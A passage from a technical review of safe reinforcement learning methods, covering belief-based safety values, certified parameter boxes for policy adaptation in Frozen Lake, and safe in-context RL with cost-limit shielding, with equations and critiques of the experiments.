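Training was unusually easy here. The researchers knew the transition probabilities, so they could solve each training task exactly by linear programming, and they measured the distance between tasks by comparing noise levels directly. For the safe policy, they used the best policy for a noise level of 0.5, the highest level, because any policy feasible there is also feasible at lower levels. A robot designer would have none of these shortcuts and would have to approximate each step, and the theorem requires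 the approximation errors to be very small.

The test used ten tasks with unknown noise levels. The baselines were Xu and Zhu's method, DOPE+ and the log-barrier method, all starting from the same safe policy. Every method explored safely, and the new method's total shortfall in return was about half that of the best baseline.

Because the compared methods shared the same safe start, the advantage comes from the stored candidates and how the agent uses them. The test suits the method well, since one number describes each task and most noise levels are close together. It gives no evidence about tasks that vary in many ways at once.

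The theorem's constants would also make this experiment very slow. Scaling costs to at most 1 per step turns the limit of 1.5 into 0.15, so no policy can have a margin above 0.15. The candidate's first weight is then at most 0.0074, which means it runs in at most about one episode in 135, and the first increase in that weight takes more than two million episodes. A practical run presumably needs looser settings than those in the proof.

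### A safety value that depends on what the agent knows

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a method that replaces the cost limit with a safety value, the probability of never entering an unsafe state. This value depends on the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible task. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every step.

Suppose a car is at a fork, and a hazard is equally likely to be on either side given the information it has. Turning left now has a safety value of 0.5, and so does turning right. If the car can first creep forward to a spot where its sensor locates the hazard correctly 90% of the time, creeping has a value of 0.9. The car starts from the same position in all three cases, but creeping has a higher value because it provides information before the car has to turn.

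Writing $s$ for the physical state and belief together, and $g(s)$ for 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise, the best achievable value satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=g(s)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The equation holds for the true probability, but also for $Q=0$ everywhere, so an algorithm that only tries to satisfy it may settle on the wrong answer. Li and colleagues therefore add a safety discount factor $\gamma_h<1$:

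$$Q(s,a)=g(s)\Big((1-\gamma_h)+\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]\Big).$$

This version provably has exactly one solution, which is the highest achievable probability of staying safe until the episode ends, if it ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. For any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the original one as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, but the difference can still be large at $\gamma_h=0.99$. For example, a policy with a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step will eventually violate the constraint, so its original value is 0, but its discounted value is 0.91.

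The practical algorithm, ISDAC, replaces the exact belief with a neural network's summary of the episode so far and learns the safety value with another network. The theorems do not cover either network's errors. In tests with the simulated HalfCheetah robot, ISDAC kept violations near zero and achieved competitive returns. A Lagrangian baseline reduced violations but did not bring them close to zero. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

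The tests varied only the reward, though. In one environment the robot had to run forwards or backwards with a speed limit of 6, and in the other it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5. Within each environment, the speed limit and the robot's dynamics stayed the same, so the same states were safe in every task. The results show that ISDAC can give up reward when the target conflicts with the limit, but they do not show whether tracking a belief makes an agent safer when the hazards are unknown.

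Li and colleagues left out the methods of Khattar, Cho and Xu and their coauthors because they could not get them to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of interaction. They suggest poor sample efficiency may be the reason.

### Gradient steps inside a certified region

Gradient steps can also be confined to a region that a program has checked in advance. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, start from a policy that is safe in one task, the source task, and a list of the state-action pairs that could lead to an unsafe state there. They compute a box around the policy's parameters in which every policy avoids all the listed pairs. An ordinary gradient method then adapts the policy to a new task, and after each step the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to its edge:

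$$\theta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\theta+\eta g,\;\theta_0-h,\;\theta_0+h\big).$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the source policy's parameters, $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the step size and $h$ the half-width of the box, which can differ for each parameter.

To certify the box, the algorithm bounds the policy's action probabilities over all parameters in it. If a state has $n$ safe actions and their total probability is above $n/(n+1)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(n+1)$. The unsafe actions together have a probability below $1/(n+1)$, so the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%.

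In a 4 by 4 Frozen Lake grid with different holes in each task, every method always reached the goal in the new task. The table shows how the adapted policies then performed in the source task, over ten seeds.

| Method | Safe episodes in the source task | Return in the source task |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained gradient steps | 10% | 0.00 |
| Penalty on changing important parameters | 60% | 0.30 |
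| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 |

This guarantee is for the opposite situation from Ni and Kamgarpour's. It covers the old task, which the agent knows, but not holes in the new one. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action, whereas PPO, the gradient method, samples actions at random to collect its data.

In principle, a designer could keep adapted policies safe in an unknown task by listing every state-action pair that is unsafe in any task and certifying one box for all of them together, but only if every state has at least one action that is safe in all tasks. The fork has no such action, because each direction is unsafe in some task. This requirement is stricter than the assumption that one policy is safe in every task. The method also needs a finite list of states, and in larger Frozen Lake grids it already lost a little performance in the new task.

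### Adapting without changing the policy's parameters

Some recent methods keep the network's parameters fixed and let it adapt through its record of earlier episodes. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train such a policy with a limit on the expected cost of every test episode, including the first. A separate Lagrange multiplier for each episode made training unstable, so their method, SCARED, uses a single multiplier for all episodes. SCARED penalizes only episodes that exceed the limit, and the worst episode determines how the multiplier changes. They prove that the stable points of an idealized version are exactly the optimal feasible policies, but not that training reaches one.

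*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on each action. A network predicts the cost still to come if the action is taken, and the action becomes exponentially less likely the more that prediction exceeds what remains of the episode's cost limit. If 2 units remain and an action has a predicted cost of 5, its weight is multiplied by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so the action remains possible. The paper's theorem bounds only how much the estimated margin can shrink in one step, and Kwon and colleagues state that it does not certify safety over a whole episode.

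Both papers use Xu and Zhu's method as a baseline, and Kwon and colleagues' HalfCheetah environment is a harder test of it than Ni and Kamgarpour's gridworld. In HalfCheetah, at target speeds not used in training, the method earned more reward than the new method, but its average cost was around 6, against a limit of 1. It started from a safe policy in the gridworld, which may explain the difference between the two results, although no experiment has isolated this.

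Kwon and colleagues also moved goals and obstacles from the center of the map to its edges, outside the training distribution, and removed the sensors that would have shown where they were. The gradient-based baselines either did not lower their costs consistently or gave up too much reward, even though better adaptation to unfamiliar tasks was the main argument for using gradients. The new method did better over about ten episodes. Its costs with the simulated point and car robots were higher than SCARED's at first, and became lower only from the third episode for the point robot and the second for the car.
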